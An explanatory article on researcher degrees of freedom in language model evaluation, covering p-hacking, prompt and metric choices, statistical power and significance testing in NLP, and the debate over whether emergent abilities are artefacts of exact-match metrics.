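# Researcher degrees of freedom in language model evaluation

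## What researcher degrees of freedom are and where they arise in testing a language model

Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices in designing, running, analysing and reporting a study that the research question leaves open. A psychologist who measures reaction times has to decide which responses were too slow to count. Someone who tests a language model has to decide how to word the questions and which answers to accept. Reviewers would accept several options for each decision, but those options don't all produce the same result. This becomes a problem when researchers choose an option after seeing how each one affects the result, and report only the one they chose.

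The term comes from psychology, where it was introduced in 2011 along with a simulation of how much damage such choices can do. People who test language models face the same problem. They mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and rank models by their scores. Models next to each other in a ranking often score within a couple of points of each other, so a choice that changes a score by that much can change their order.

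### Four small freedoms and a song

In psychology, a result conventionally counts as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of data at least this extreme if the null hypothesis holds, meaning that there is no real effect. A researcher who runs one planned test on a nonexistent effect should therefore get a false positive 5% of the time. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated a researcher taking up to four common liberties. They generated random data with no effect, usually with 20 observations in each of two groups, repeated each scenario 15,000 times, and counted how often at least one test was significant.

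| Freedom | False positives at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Two outcome measures (correlation 0.5), tested singly and as an average | 9.5% |
| Ten more observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Controlling for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, or for neither | 11.7% |
| Three conditions, with a free choice of which to compare | 12.6% |
| The two measures plus the extra observations | 14.4% |
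| The same plus the gender controls | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

None of these choices looks like cheating. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at interim results before deciding when to stop collecting data. Even at a stricter threshold of p < 0.01, the four freedoms together produce a false positive 21.5% of the time.

Each test of a nonexistent effect has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so k independent tests all find nothing with probability 0.95^k, and the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k. For ten tests, that is about 40%. Real choices are rarely independent, because they reuse the same data. The first row of the table involves three tests, for which the formula gives 14.3%, but the simulated rate was 9.5%. Two of the measures overlap and the third is their average, so a chance swing in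 one tends to show up in the others. If the measures were perfectly correlated, the extra tests would add nothing and the rate would stay at 5%. Ten rewordings of a prompt, put to the same model on the same questions, are also far from independent, and for choices like these the formula is better read as an upper limit on the false positive rate than as an estimate of it.

Simmons and colleagues also ran an experiment with real people. In the short version of their report, twenty undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their birth date and their father's age. With father's age as a control, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (20.1 against 21.5 years, p = 0.040), though a song cannot change anyone's birth date. Every statement in this version was true, but it left out details that appear later in the paper.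 The full version mentions 34 students, a third song, ten further questions, and a check for significance after roughly every ten participants. Without the control for father's age, the gap shrank to 20.3 against 21.2 years (p = 0.33).

The simulation doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because it doesn't measure how many researchers use all four freedoms or how many of the effects they study are unreal. Its 61% is the false positive rate for someone who uses all four on an effect that does not exist. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) recounts that many later articles quoted the 2011 paper as a sign of a high risk, or even a high rate, of false positives in the psychological literature. Likewise, if a change of prompt can move a language model's score by ten points, it doesn't follow that anyone chose the prompt for that reason.

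### Forking paths

The imaginary researcher in the simulation tries several analyses and keeps the best. Most real researchers say they ran only one, and often they did, but Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that this does not remove the problem. Write y for the data, φ for the set of analysis choices (such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare) and T for the test statistic. With preregistration, where researchers publish a dated plan before the results can be known, φ is fixed in advance and the test is T(y; φ). A researcher who is fishing computes T for many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think the usual situation is T(y; φ(y)), where the researcher runs a single test but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. They call these alternatives forking paths.

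Their example is a study of whether Democrats do better on a mathematics problem about health care and Republicans on one about the military. A pattern found only among men would fit the theory, since men may be more ideological, but so would a pattern found only among women, since women may be more sensitive to context. The researcher sees one data set and runs the one test that seems natural for it, without intending to deceive or being aware of making a choice. The 5% guarantee still fails, because it holds only when φ does not depend on y.

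Gelman and Loken acknowledge that criticising researchers for analyses they never ran may seem unfair. They answer that a p-value is itself a statement about data that never occurred, so anyone who reports one has already accepted this kind of reasoning. This answer works for psychologists who report p-values, but it is weaker for a bare benchmark score, which comes without one. Even so, the claim that one model beats another still depends on what the evaluator would have done with other results. Gelman and Loken add that forking paths do the most harm when effects and samples are small and measurements are noisy. The choice of prompt is therefore more likely to overturn a two-point lead on a benchmark than a forty-point lead, which would survive most choices.

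One response is multiverse analysis, proposed by Steegen et al. (2016), in which researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. Steegen et al. reanalysed a study that had found that the effect of fertility on how religious women were depended on their relationship status, with p = 0.012 in the first of two samples. Preparing that sample required five decisions, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is "dating" is single. After Steegen et al. removed inconsistent combinations, 120 remained, of which seven gave a significant result. Where possible, they had taken the alternatives from the original researchers' publications, so it is hard to dismiss them as contrived.

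A multiverse moves some of the freedom to a different place, since somebody has to decide which combinations are reasonable. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, describe two teams who ran analyses of this kind on the same data about teenagers and digital technology. One team concluded that any association with well-being was small. The other, looking at girls and social media, found a substantial negative one. Rohrer and colleagues also warn against reading the share of combinations as a probability: seven out of 120 does not mean a 6% chance that the effect is real. They value the method mainly as a tool for reflection and criticism. (Gelman is a co-author of the 2016 proposal too.)

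Machine learning researchers took up the idea some years later. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggested reporting results for all reasonable hyperparameters, the settings researchers fix before training, such as the learning rate. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) ran such an analysis for optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights, and found that claims about which optimizer is better depend heavily on the learning rate.

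### One question's way through an evaluation

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, divides benchmark testing into three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The individual choices are easier to see by following one question. Our example is a school science question that asks which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis. It has four options, and the correct answer is C, carbon dioxide.

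The question reaches the model only because somebody put it in a dataset and the evaluator picked that dataset over others. It then passes through a harness, the software and settings that present tasks to a model and turn its output into a score. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who develop a popular harness, point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that almost every question in ARC, a benchmark of science questions like this one, has four options, but one has five. Whoever writes the harness must notice this and decide how to handle it.

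Researchers also choose the prompt format. The harness can list all four options and ask for a letter, or it can show the question alone and check to which of the four answer texts the model assigns the highest probability, a format known as cloze. Both are common. On ARC's harder questions, Biderman and colleagues found that Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with cloze and 72.4% with letters, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%. Llama-2-7B's score hardly changed, so its lead over Falcon-7B was about three points with cloze and about seventeen with letters. These are small models from 2023, and the size of the swing need not carry over to current ones. A quick trial does not reliably identify the best wording either. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top-ranked prompt often changes with the evaluation conditions, especially on small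 budgets.

A language model gives probabilities for the next piece of text, and the harness turns these into an answer. It can take the most likely continuation each time (temperature zero) or sample at random, with the random choices fixed by a number called the seed. The evaluator also decides how many attempts the model gets and whether one success is enough.

Suppose the model now writes, "B is tempting, but plants release oxygen, so C." A program that extracts the first letter it finds will mark the model wrong, while one that extracts the last will mark it right. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) examined this step in benchmarks that combine images with text. When a model's answer rambles, part of its score comes from a grading rule that no paper wrote down. The proposed remedy is to state the rule, report how often it applies, and publish more than one score, which takes almost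 no effort.

Answers to science questions are scored as right or wrong, but open-ended tasks often need another model as judge, and the judge's instructions are also a choice. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, kept two models' answers to 500 prompts fixed and had GPT-4.1 compare them under eight sets of instructions, a small multiverse. One set asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions. It lowered the candidate model's score by 4.09 points out of 100, mostly because the judge called ties on 43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5%. Another set, which told the judge to put accuracy first, moved the score by only half a point but changed the outcome on 26.9% of prompts.

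The mark for our question is then averaged with the others. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, covers 57 subjects with different numbers of questions. According to Biderman and colleagues, averaging over all questions and averaging the subject scores give results that differ by several percentage points. They consider the first method correct and add that authors often don't say which they used.

An average means little without a baseline, the system against which the evaluator compares the new model or method. The evaluator can rerun the baseline in the same harness or copy a figure from someone else's report. Sometimes only copying is possible. The developers of the first Llama model, for example, took their figures for two competitors from technical reports because neither competitor was public. An evaluator can tilt the comparison by hacking a setting, which means choosing a shared test setting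 after seeing results and reporting only the favourable one. They can also nerf the baseline, which means weakening it, for instance by tuning it less than their own system. An evaluator who puts little effort into elicitation (the prompts, tools and settings that get a model's best performance) will understate what the model under test can do.

Researchers make the last choices when they write the report, where they decide which runs to show and how to summarise them. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) is an unusual case of researchers auditing their own work. They had ranked eight model variants by how consistently each recovered the structure of a prompt, but the full ranking did not hold up when they re-examined it. Four more of their results depended on undocumented choices, such as the timeout after which they classed a slow model as unavailable.

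Testing a language model involves choices at eight steps: dataset, prompt, sampling, extraction, metric, averaging, baseline and report. Two options at each step would give 256 combinations, although many would produce nearly the same score. One complete set of harness choices is called a configuration. Testing agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, involves further choices. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of AI measurement bodies, lists the design of the scaffolding (the software built around the model) and the set-up of the sandbox in which the agent works.

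### How far the comparison with psychology goes

In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) compare research errors in psychology and machine learning. Psychologists tend to search, often without noticing, for an analysis that reaches significance, while machine learning researchers search for one that beats the best previous score. In both fields, researchers transform or filter data after seeing results and leave failed attempts out of the paper. Machine learning authors often do not say how many models they trained before the one they highlight. Hullman and colleagues also repeatedly raise the problem of weak baselines, citing work in which tuning every model enough mostly erased the claimed differences between generative adversarial networks, a family of image generators.

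The comparison does not extend to p-values. Machine learning papers usually report that one score is higher than another, seldom test a null hypothesis, and often give no margin of error. Without a test, there is no 5% error rate for the free choices to inflate, so the simulation's 61% has no direct counterpart. Instead, the choices distort the size of a lead, or which model is ahead. This distortion is harder to expose than the one in psychology, where researchers had committed to an error rate and critics could show that they were exceeding it.

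Rerunning a language model evaluation is also far cheaper than rerunning a psychology experiment. A psychologist who wants to try another design needs new participants, whereas Yorke collected about 17,000 verdicts in a day. This makes it easy to search for a flattering configuration, but just as easy to publish the results from every configuration tried. However, Biderman and colleagues note that running full benchmark suites on commercial models is expensive, that the cost weighs most on independent researchers, and that outsiders cannot access some models at all. Evaluations "are not just scorecards: they are advertisements," they write, and developers have investors and customers to impress.

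Many machine learning groups test on the same questions, whereas each psychology lab recruits its own participants. Sharing a test set removes one of the freedoms in the 2011 simulation, since nobody can add ten more questions to a standard benchmark to get a better result. But it also makes claims harder to check against new data. Hullman and colleagues observe that a dataset's makers rarely specify the population it stands for, so new data cannot refute the claim that a method reached a given accuracy on it. Few researchers have tried to draw a fresh sample, and those who did found that the original claims no longer held.

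### Noise, selection and construct validity

A score can mislead through noise, through selection or through poor construct validity, and a remedy for one may leave the others untouched.

Noise is the variation that remains when nobody changes anything. Yorke ran the default judge three times at temperature zero, with the same answers and the same version of the judge. The total scores were close, at 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50, but between any two runs the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts on average. Against published results for 27 other models, those scores placed the candidate 11th, 7th and 11th. The accuracy-first instructions changed 26.9% of outcomes, but most of that change would have happened on a plain rerun. Repeating runs and adding questions both reduce noise.

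Selection bias is the upward error that comes from presenting the best of several noisy scores as if it were the only one. For example, a developer who ran that judge three times and published only the 7th place would be reporting a real but misleading result. Readers can allow for the bias only if they know how many attempts there were.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Falcon-7B scored 25.9% on lettered science questions, about what guessing would score with four options. It scored 40.2% in the cloze format, so the model had some knowledge of science but apparently could not handle the lettered format. A thousand reruns of the lettered version, with no selection among them, would have given a very precise score that was still a poor measure of that knowledge. Hullman and colleagues raise a similar worry about "reading comprehension"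 tests that a model can pass without using the passage.

Leakage of test data into training is a different problem. If the photosynthesis question was in the training data, the model may have memorised that the answer is C, and a correct answer would then not be evidence of understanding, whatever the prompt or metric. The usual defence is to keep the questions secret. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data they have not seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes. Even with secret questions, whoever runs the test must still choose a prompt, an extraction rule and a way to average the scores.

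## Significance tests in language processing: the 2014 study of metrics, sample size and covariates

Machine learning researchers usually did without p-values, but in the early 2010s many in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models, tested whether one system was significantly better than another. In *What's in a p-value in NLP?*, Søgaard, Johannsen and colleagues (2014) examined how far readers could trust those tests. The programs they compared were far simpler than today's models, but evaluators still face the same choices of metric, amount of test data and subset to report.

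### Three tasks and three pairs of systems

Søgaard and colleagues compared two existing systems on each task. For part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, they compared the LAPOS and Stanford taggers on ten test sets, from biomedical text to Twitter. Both taggers were trained on the same *Wall Street Journal* articles. For dependency parsing, which identifies the word that each word depends on grammatically, they compared MaltParser with a neural parser from Stanford on six test sets. For finding names in news text, they used the output of the two best systems from a 2003 competition.

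The study mainly used the bootstrap test, which draws many artificial test sets from the real one, sampling with replacement, and recomputes the gap between two systems on each. If the gap varies widely across these sets, one system's lead on the real test set may be due to which sentences happened to be included.

On the standard metric, the share of words tagged correctly, the taggers differed significantly (p < 0.05) on three of the ten test sets. LAPOS did better on two of these and Stanford on one. Across all ten sets the average gap was about 0.12 points, which was not significant (p ≈ 0.14). It would be fair to call the taggers about equally good, but a researcher who wanted to favor LAPOS could have reported only the two sets where it was significantly better.

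### Choosing the metric, the subset and the amount of data

Researchers also evaluate taggers by averaging accuracy sentence by sentence, or by counting only words that did not appear in the training data. When either word or sentence accuracy could be chosen, the taggers differed significantly on four of the ten sets. Adding accuracy on unknown words as a third option raised this to nine by Søgaard and colleagues' count, although the p-values in their table give eight. The name-finding systems did not differ significantly on the usual overall score (p ≈ 0.15), but choosing the most favourable score from those for people, places and other types of name lowered the average p-value to 0.02.

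These systems may really differ, so Søgaard and colleagues also simulated a case with no difference. They drew 1,000 pairs of samples from one distribution, with 100 random values in each sample. Using a single metric gave a false positive in 4.8% of trials. Choosing between that metric and a noisy copy of it gave 10.0%, which is oddly high, since even two independent metrics should give only 9.75%. Choosing between two random halves of the data gave 9.5%, and choosing both metric and half gave 16.2%.

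In practice, researchers split test sets by a covariate, a variable that itself helps predict the result, rather than at random. Parsing researchers, for example, often reported results only for sentences up to some length. On emails, LAPOS was significantly better than Stanford on sentences shorter than 16 words, but not on those shorter than 14 or on those of up to 22 words. A researcher free to pick the maximum length could find a significant difference on eight of the ten test sets.

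Significance could also vanish when the researchers added data. On six of the ten tagging sets, a gap that was significant at one sample size was not significant at a larger one, even excluding the smallest samples, which had 500 words. Something similar happened when the researchers repeatedly sampled part of the emails set for the parsers. On one of the two standard parsing metrics, the result was significant in 14% of samples with a tenth of the data and 22% of samples with three quarters of it, but not on the full set (p = 0.083).

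Søgaard and colleagues take this as a sign that small samples produce false positives. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because a real but small difference would also move in and out of significance if its p-value stayed near 0.05. On two of the six tagging sets, the gap was significant again when all the data were used. The experiment does show that someone free to stop at any sample size gets several chances at a significant result, like the psychologist who adds ten participants after a failed test. An evaluator who runs only part of a benchmark to save money has a similar choice of sample size.

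### How many significant findings are false

The share of significant findings that are false depends on both the significance level and how many of the tested ideas work, so a 5% significance level does not mean that 5% of significant findings are false. Søgaard and colleagues estimated this share with a formula from John Ioannidis's 2005 essay on medical research.

Suppose researchers test N new systems, and a fraction π of these really are improvements. The power of a test, written 1 − β, is the probability that it detects a real effect, so the tests correctly pick out (1 − β)πN improvements. The other (1 − π)N systems are no better than the old ones, and at significance level α the tests wrongly pass α(1 − π)N of them. Dividing the false positives by all positives removes N:

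share of positives that are false = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + (1 − β)π]

Søgaard and colleagues assumed a power of 0.5 and one real improvement for every ten failures (π = 1/11). Out of 1,100 new systems, 100 would then be real improvements, and the tests would detect 50 of them. At α = 0.05, the other 1,000 systems would yield 50 false positives, so half of all significant findings would be false. At α = 0.01, the share would fall to one in six. To bring it below 5%, they proposed a cut-off of 0.0025. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, would give the same cut-off for twenty tests at an overall level of 0.05.

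The answer moves a great deal with π. The table keeps power at 0.5.

| Share of tested systems that are real improvements (π) | False positives among findings at p < 0.05 | At p < 0.0025 | Cut-off needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 33% | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 20 | 66% | 9% | 0.0014 |
| 1 in 11 (the 2014 estimate) | 50% | 4.8% | 0.0026 |
| 1 in 4 | 23% | 1.5% | 0.009 |
| 1 in 2 | 9% | 0.5% | 0.026 |

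Søgaard and colleagues had no data on π and call their parameters "somewhat arbitrary". They reasoned that researchers get a positive result about once in seven attempts, since anyone who needed more would never get to write papers. But this rate assumes that tests detect every real improvement. With a power of 0.5, their own figures imply one success in eleven. A rate of one in seven would then require a π of about 0.21, and 28% of significant findings would be false, not 50%. In medicine, Ioannidis argued that most published findings were false, while the biostatisticians Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek later estimated the rate at about 14%.

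A different weakness makes the cut-off of 0.0025 too lenient. The calculation assumes that power stays at 0.5 however strict the test becomes, but on a fixed test set a stricter cut-off misses more real improvements. For a typical two-sided test with a power of 0.5 at α = 0.05, power falls to about 0.14 at α = 0.0025, and about 15% of the significant results would be false. Reducing that share below 5% would require a cut-off near 0.0002 or a larger test set.

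### Test sets too small for the leads they measure

Six years later, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated the statistical power of NLP experiments. It illustrates power with two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A study with 100 people has a better than 80% chance of detecting this preference, while one with 25 has about a 30% chance. Researchers conventionally call a study underpowered if its power is below 80%.

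Card and colleagues then examined GLUE, a popular collection of language understanding tests. When two models answer the same questions, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right help determine which is better, so power depends on how often the models agree. Card and colleagues estimated this agreement from the predictions of ten strong models and calculated the smallest lead detectable with 80% power on each test. On MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing and has 1,725 items, the smallest detectable lead was 1.62 points, or about 28 items. Papers that claimed a new record on MRPC reported an average improvement of 0.63 points, or about 11 items. On a test of duplicate questions with 390,965 items, the smallest detectable lead was 0.11 points, below the average claimed improvement of 0.36.

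Most of the papers had reported no significance test on the test set, so Card and colleagues had to predict the results of such tests. They estimated that only 46% of the claimed improvements came from adequately powered comparisons, and that about 51% would have been significant.

Low power causes researchers to miss real improvements and distorts the size of those they find. When the test set is small, only an unusually large gap reaches significance, so the significant gaps tend to overstate the true ones. This is another case of selection bias, caused here by the significance threshold.

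Machine translation experiments had somewhat more power. Researchers mostly evaluate translations with BLEU, an automatic score for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. Card and colleagues estimated that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences gives about 75% power to detect a one-point difference in BLEU. Studies in which people rate a system's output had less power. The most common design at a large 2019 conference used three raters and 100 items, and under typical conditions it had adequate power only for differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

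### Machine translation stops testing

Adequate power helps only if researchers run a significance test. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, annotated 769 papers published between 2010 and 2020. The share that tested significance peaked at 65% in 2011 and dropped sharply after 2016. Overall, 74.3% of the papers relied on BLEU alone, with no other metric and no human evaluation, and this share rose to 82.1% for 2019 and 2020. At least 108 new metrics appeared over the decade, but 89% of them were never used in a main conference paper other than those that proposed them.

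By 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their own scores with scores copied from earlier work. Copying rules out a significance test, because the test requires the other system's translations. The comparison is also valid only if both papers computed BLEU in the same way. When Marie and colleagues processed one system's translations in several common ways before scoring them, the BLEU scores ranged from 25.5 to 27.8.

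A large difference between two scores is not necessarily statistically significant. When Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence in a translation system's output with a single token repeated 10,000 times, the BLEU score fell by 6.8 points, yet a bootstrap test found no significant difference. Of the papers they examined from 2019 and 2020, 17.4% had all four problems they looked for: BLEU as the only metric, copied scores with no tool to make them comparable, no significance test, and comparisons between systems that had used different data.

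### What a stricter test leaves open

Critics can object that a significance test deals only with sampling noise, so requiring a smaller p-value does not address the choice of dataset or metric. Søgaard and colleagues' results support this objection. At their cut-off of 0.0025, the taggers still differ significantly on three of the ten test sets by the standard metric, and on six if researchers can choose any of the metrics. (Two rows of their table are nearly identical, possibly because of a copying error, so the six may be five.) The extra differences all come from unknown words, where the taggers do seem to differ, but a p-value cannot show whether unknown words are what matters.

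Marie and colleagues found a clearer case in a 2020 competition for translating Japanese into English. One system beat another by 1.1 BLEU points, a statistically significant difference. The two systems did not differ significantly on chrF, a metric based on character sequences that agrees better with human judgement than BLEU does, and human evaluators ranked the system with the lower BLEU score first.

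Corrections can still help when researchers search through metrics. A researcher who reports trying three metrics can divide the significance level by three, and readers can check the result. The correction fails when researchers hide the attempts or the metric is biased. Søgaard and colleagues recognized these limits and proposed a significance level of 0.0025 only for perfect metrics and unbiased data. Otherwise, they recommended testing across several datasets and reporting every available metric.

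Model judges have made biased metrics a more pressing problem. If a judge favours long answers, a system that writes longer ones gains an unearned advantage across questions, and adding questions only makes the p-value smaller. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with human raters. Arawjo recommends having people label a small sample, estimating the judge's bias from it and correcting the test accordingly, though this works only if the human labels measure the right thing.

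A confidence interval gives a range for the size of the difference. This is useful because, as *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) points out, even a very small difference can be significant in a large sample. However, an interval reflects only the sources of variation included in its calculation. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) argue in *Beyond statistical significance* that scores vary because of the model as well as the data, and that researchers need to account for both.

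### How often papers report a test or an interval

The best recent counts of how often papers use statistical tests mostly cover work published before 2025. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2024), GPT-4o labeled a larger collection of papers ending in June 2024. About a quarter of those that claimed state-of-the-art results included statistical tests, and the share fell between 2023 and 2024.

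The blog post *Why Most Published Findings at SIGIR Are (Probably) False* (2025) covers a sample of 64 papers from that year's SIGIR conference, in the neighbouring field of information retrieval. Of the 63 papers that made multiple comparisons, 25 tested significance, and only two of those 25 (8%) corrected for the number of tests.

No comparable count seems to exist for language model papers from 2025 or 2026, but individual cases suggest that the habit persists. *SHARP* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, reports no error bars, intervals or tests in its main tables and acknowledges this in its checklist. Arawjo wrote in September 2026 that in AI evaluation "statistics is an afterthought, if it is a thought at all".

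This has continued despite repeated warnings. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024 in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* and sorted their complaints into 22 recurring concerns, including lax significance thresholds and low power. Researchers who apply machine learning to graphs (networks of linked items) have changed their habits more than those in language processing. According to *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), the share of graph learning papers that give standard deviations for a good part of their results rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022, and has stayed there since.

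## Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

The choice of metric could decide whether one tagger or parser from 2014 was significantly better than another. It can also decide whether a family of models seems to improve steadily or suddenly as its models get larger. Researchers have argued about this since Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of tasks at which small models failed and large ones succeeded.

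### The claim that abilities appear suddenly

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph of scores against model size or training compute, the line stays near chance and then climbs well above it. Extending the flat part would not have predicted the climb.

One of their graphs shows scores on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, a task from BIG-Bench, which is a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Google's LaMDA models did so at 68 billion. Two of the researchers also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and listed 67 as emergent, though they acknowledged that what counts as "near-random"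 is partly subjective.

If abilities really arrive this way, tests of today's models give little warning of what a larger model will be able to do, and some of those abilities could be dangerous.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that the metric played a part. Exact match gives credit only for answers identical to the correct one. They therefore rescored six BIG-Bench tasks with cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The loss improved even among small models whose ordinary scores were near chance. But on three tasks, metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU, still showed a jump. Many of the other emergent tasks were classification tasks, where an answer cannot be partly right. Wei and colleagues concluded that the lack of partial credit was "at best an incomplete explanation".

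### How exact match makes steady progress look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, thought the metric could explain much more than that. Language models generate tokens, which are short chunks of text. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, for example as (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability p that the model gets a given token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly.

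If an answer has k tokens and each is right or wrong independently of the others, the probability that the whole answer is right is p^k. The expected number of wrong tokens is k(1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens, the two measures look like this:

| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
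| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

If a model's answer is ten tokens long and its errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 cuts the expected number of errors from five to two but raises the exact-match score by only about 11 points. Raising accuracy from 0.80 to 0.99 removes fewer than two more errors but adds about 80 points.

The formula gives a steep curve but no break, so Schaeffer and colleagues add two other factors, one of which is a small test set. A model with p = 0.50 answers about one question in a thousand correctly. On a test of 100 questions, it would score zero about nine times out of ten, and its lowest possible score above zero would be 1%. On 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right. A flat line at zero may therefore mean only that the test had too few questions to measure a low accuracy.

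A shortage of large models also contributes to the appearance of emergence. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran their experiments, OpenAI offered four sizes of GPT-3, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. A steep but continuous improvement between those two sizes would look like a jump.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes a much-cited set of results for three-digit addition: 1% correct with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. By the formula, if each answer had three digits and the model got each digit right independently, the accuracy per digit would be the cube root of those scores, or about 22%, 43% and 93%, which looks far less like a sudden leap. The conversion is rough because errors in neighbouring digits are related and some sums have four digits. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their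 independence assumption is false and say only that the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and deliberate jumps in vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic. They had the four GPT-3 models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to reach the correct answer, and reported a smooth improvement with size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model's exact-match accuracy was above chance. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer at roughly the rate the formula predicts.

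Other companies' models were mostly closed to outsiders, so Schaeffer and colleagues next surveyed published BIG-Bench results. If an ability appears suddenly, it should do so under any reasonable metric. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence by an automatic score. Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities included only four metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option.

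The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how much of BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. If nearly all tasks used them, nearly all emergent cases would appear under them, whatever the cause of the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that many tasks have several metrics, so jumps could have appeared under the others. They also rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

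The last test used image models, for which Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with size. They then invented a metric that counted only the images reconstructed with an error below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs the networks seemed to acquire the ability all at once. Networks that recognise handwritten characters showed similar jumps when they were given credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly.

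This experiment proves that a metric can create a jump where progress is smooth, but it cannot prove that metrics created the jumps in language models. The paper's limitations section states that it does not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in public, telling Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

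It would be unfair to read the case as one of metric hacking. Wei and colleagues were mostly collecting earlier results, on benchmarks that came with their own metrics. They did pick out the tasks that jumped after seeing the curves, and they published the full list. Schaeffer and colleagues worry about that kind of selection as well. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, they count roughly a million combinations in which a jump could turn up by chance. (Their figures actually multiply to 88,000, which is still plenty.)

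### Disputes over the rescored plots

Berti and colleagues re-examined the arithmetic graphs and found them less smooth than Schaeffer and colleagues had said. Several of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and Schaeffer and colleagues judged the match with the mathematical model by eye, without error bounds or a statistical test. The criticism is reasonable, but each curve covers only four model sizes, which is too few to establish that progress is either smooth or abrupt.

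Berti and colleagues also object to the graph with the extra test questions because it has a logarithmic accuracy axis, where a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as a rise from 0.1% to 1%. For longer answers, accuracy still goes from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest model, and they ask why that should not count as a jump. The two groups partly disagree about what has to be explained. Schaeffer and colleagues deny that the change is sharp and unpredictable, and their own formula predicts a large rise, while Berti and colleagues consider a rise that large to be the emergent ability.

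Their most telling objection is that edit distance measures how much an answer looks like the right one, which is a poor guide to whether the model can add. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. If each digit is a token, a model that answers 2724 gets the same score as one that answers 9725, although the first is off by 7,000 and the second by one.

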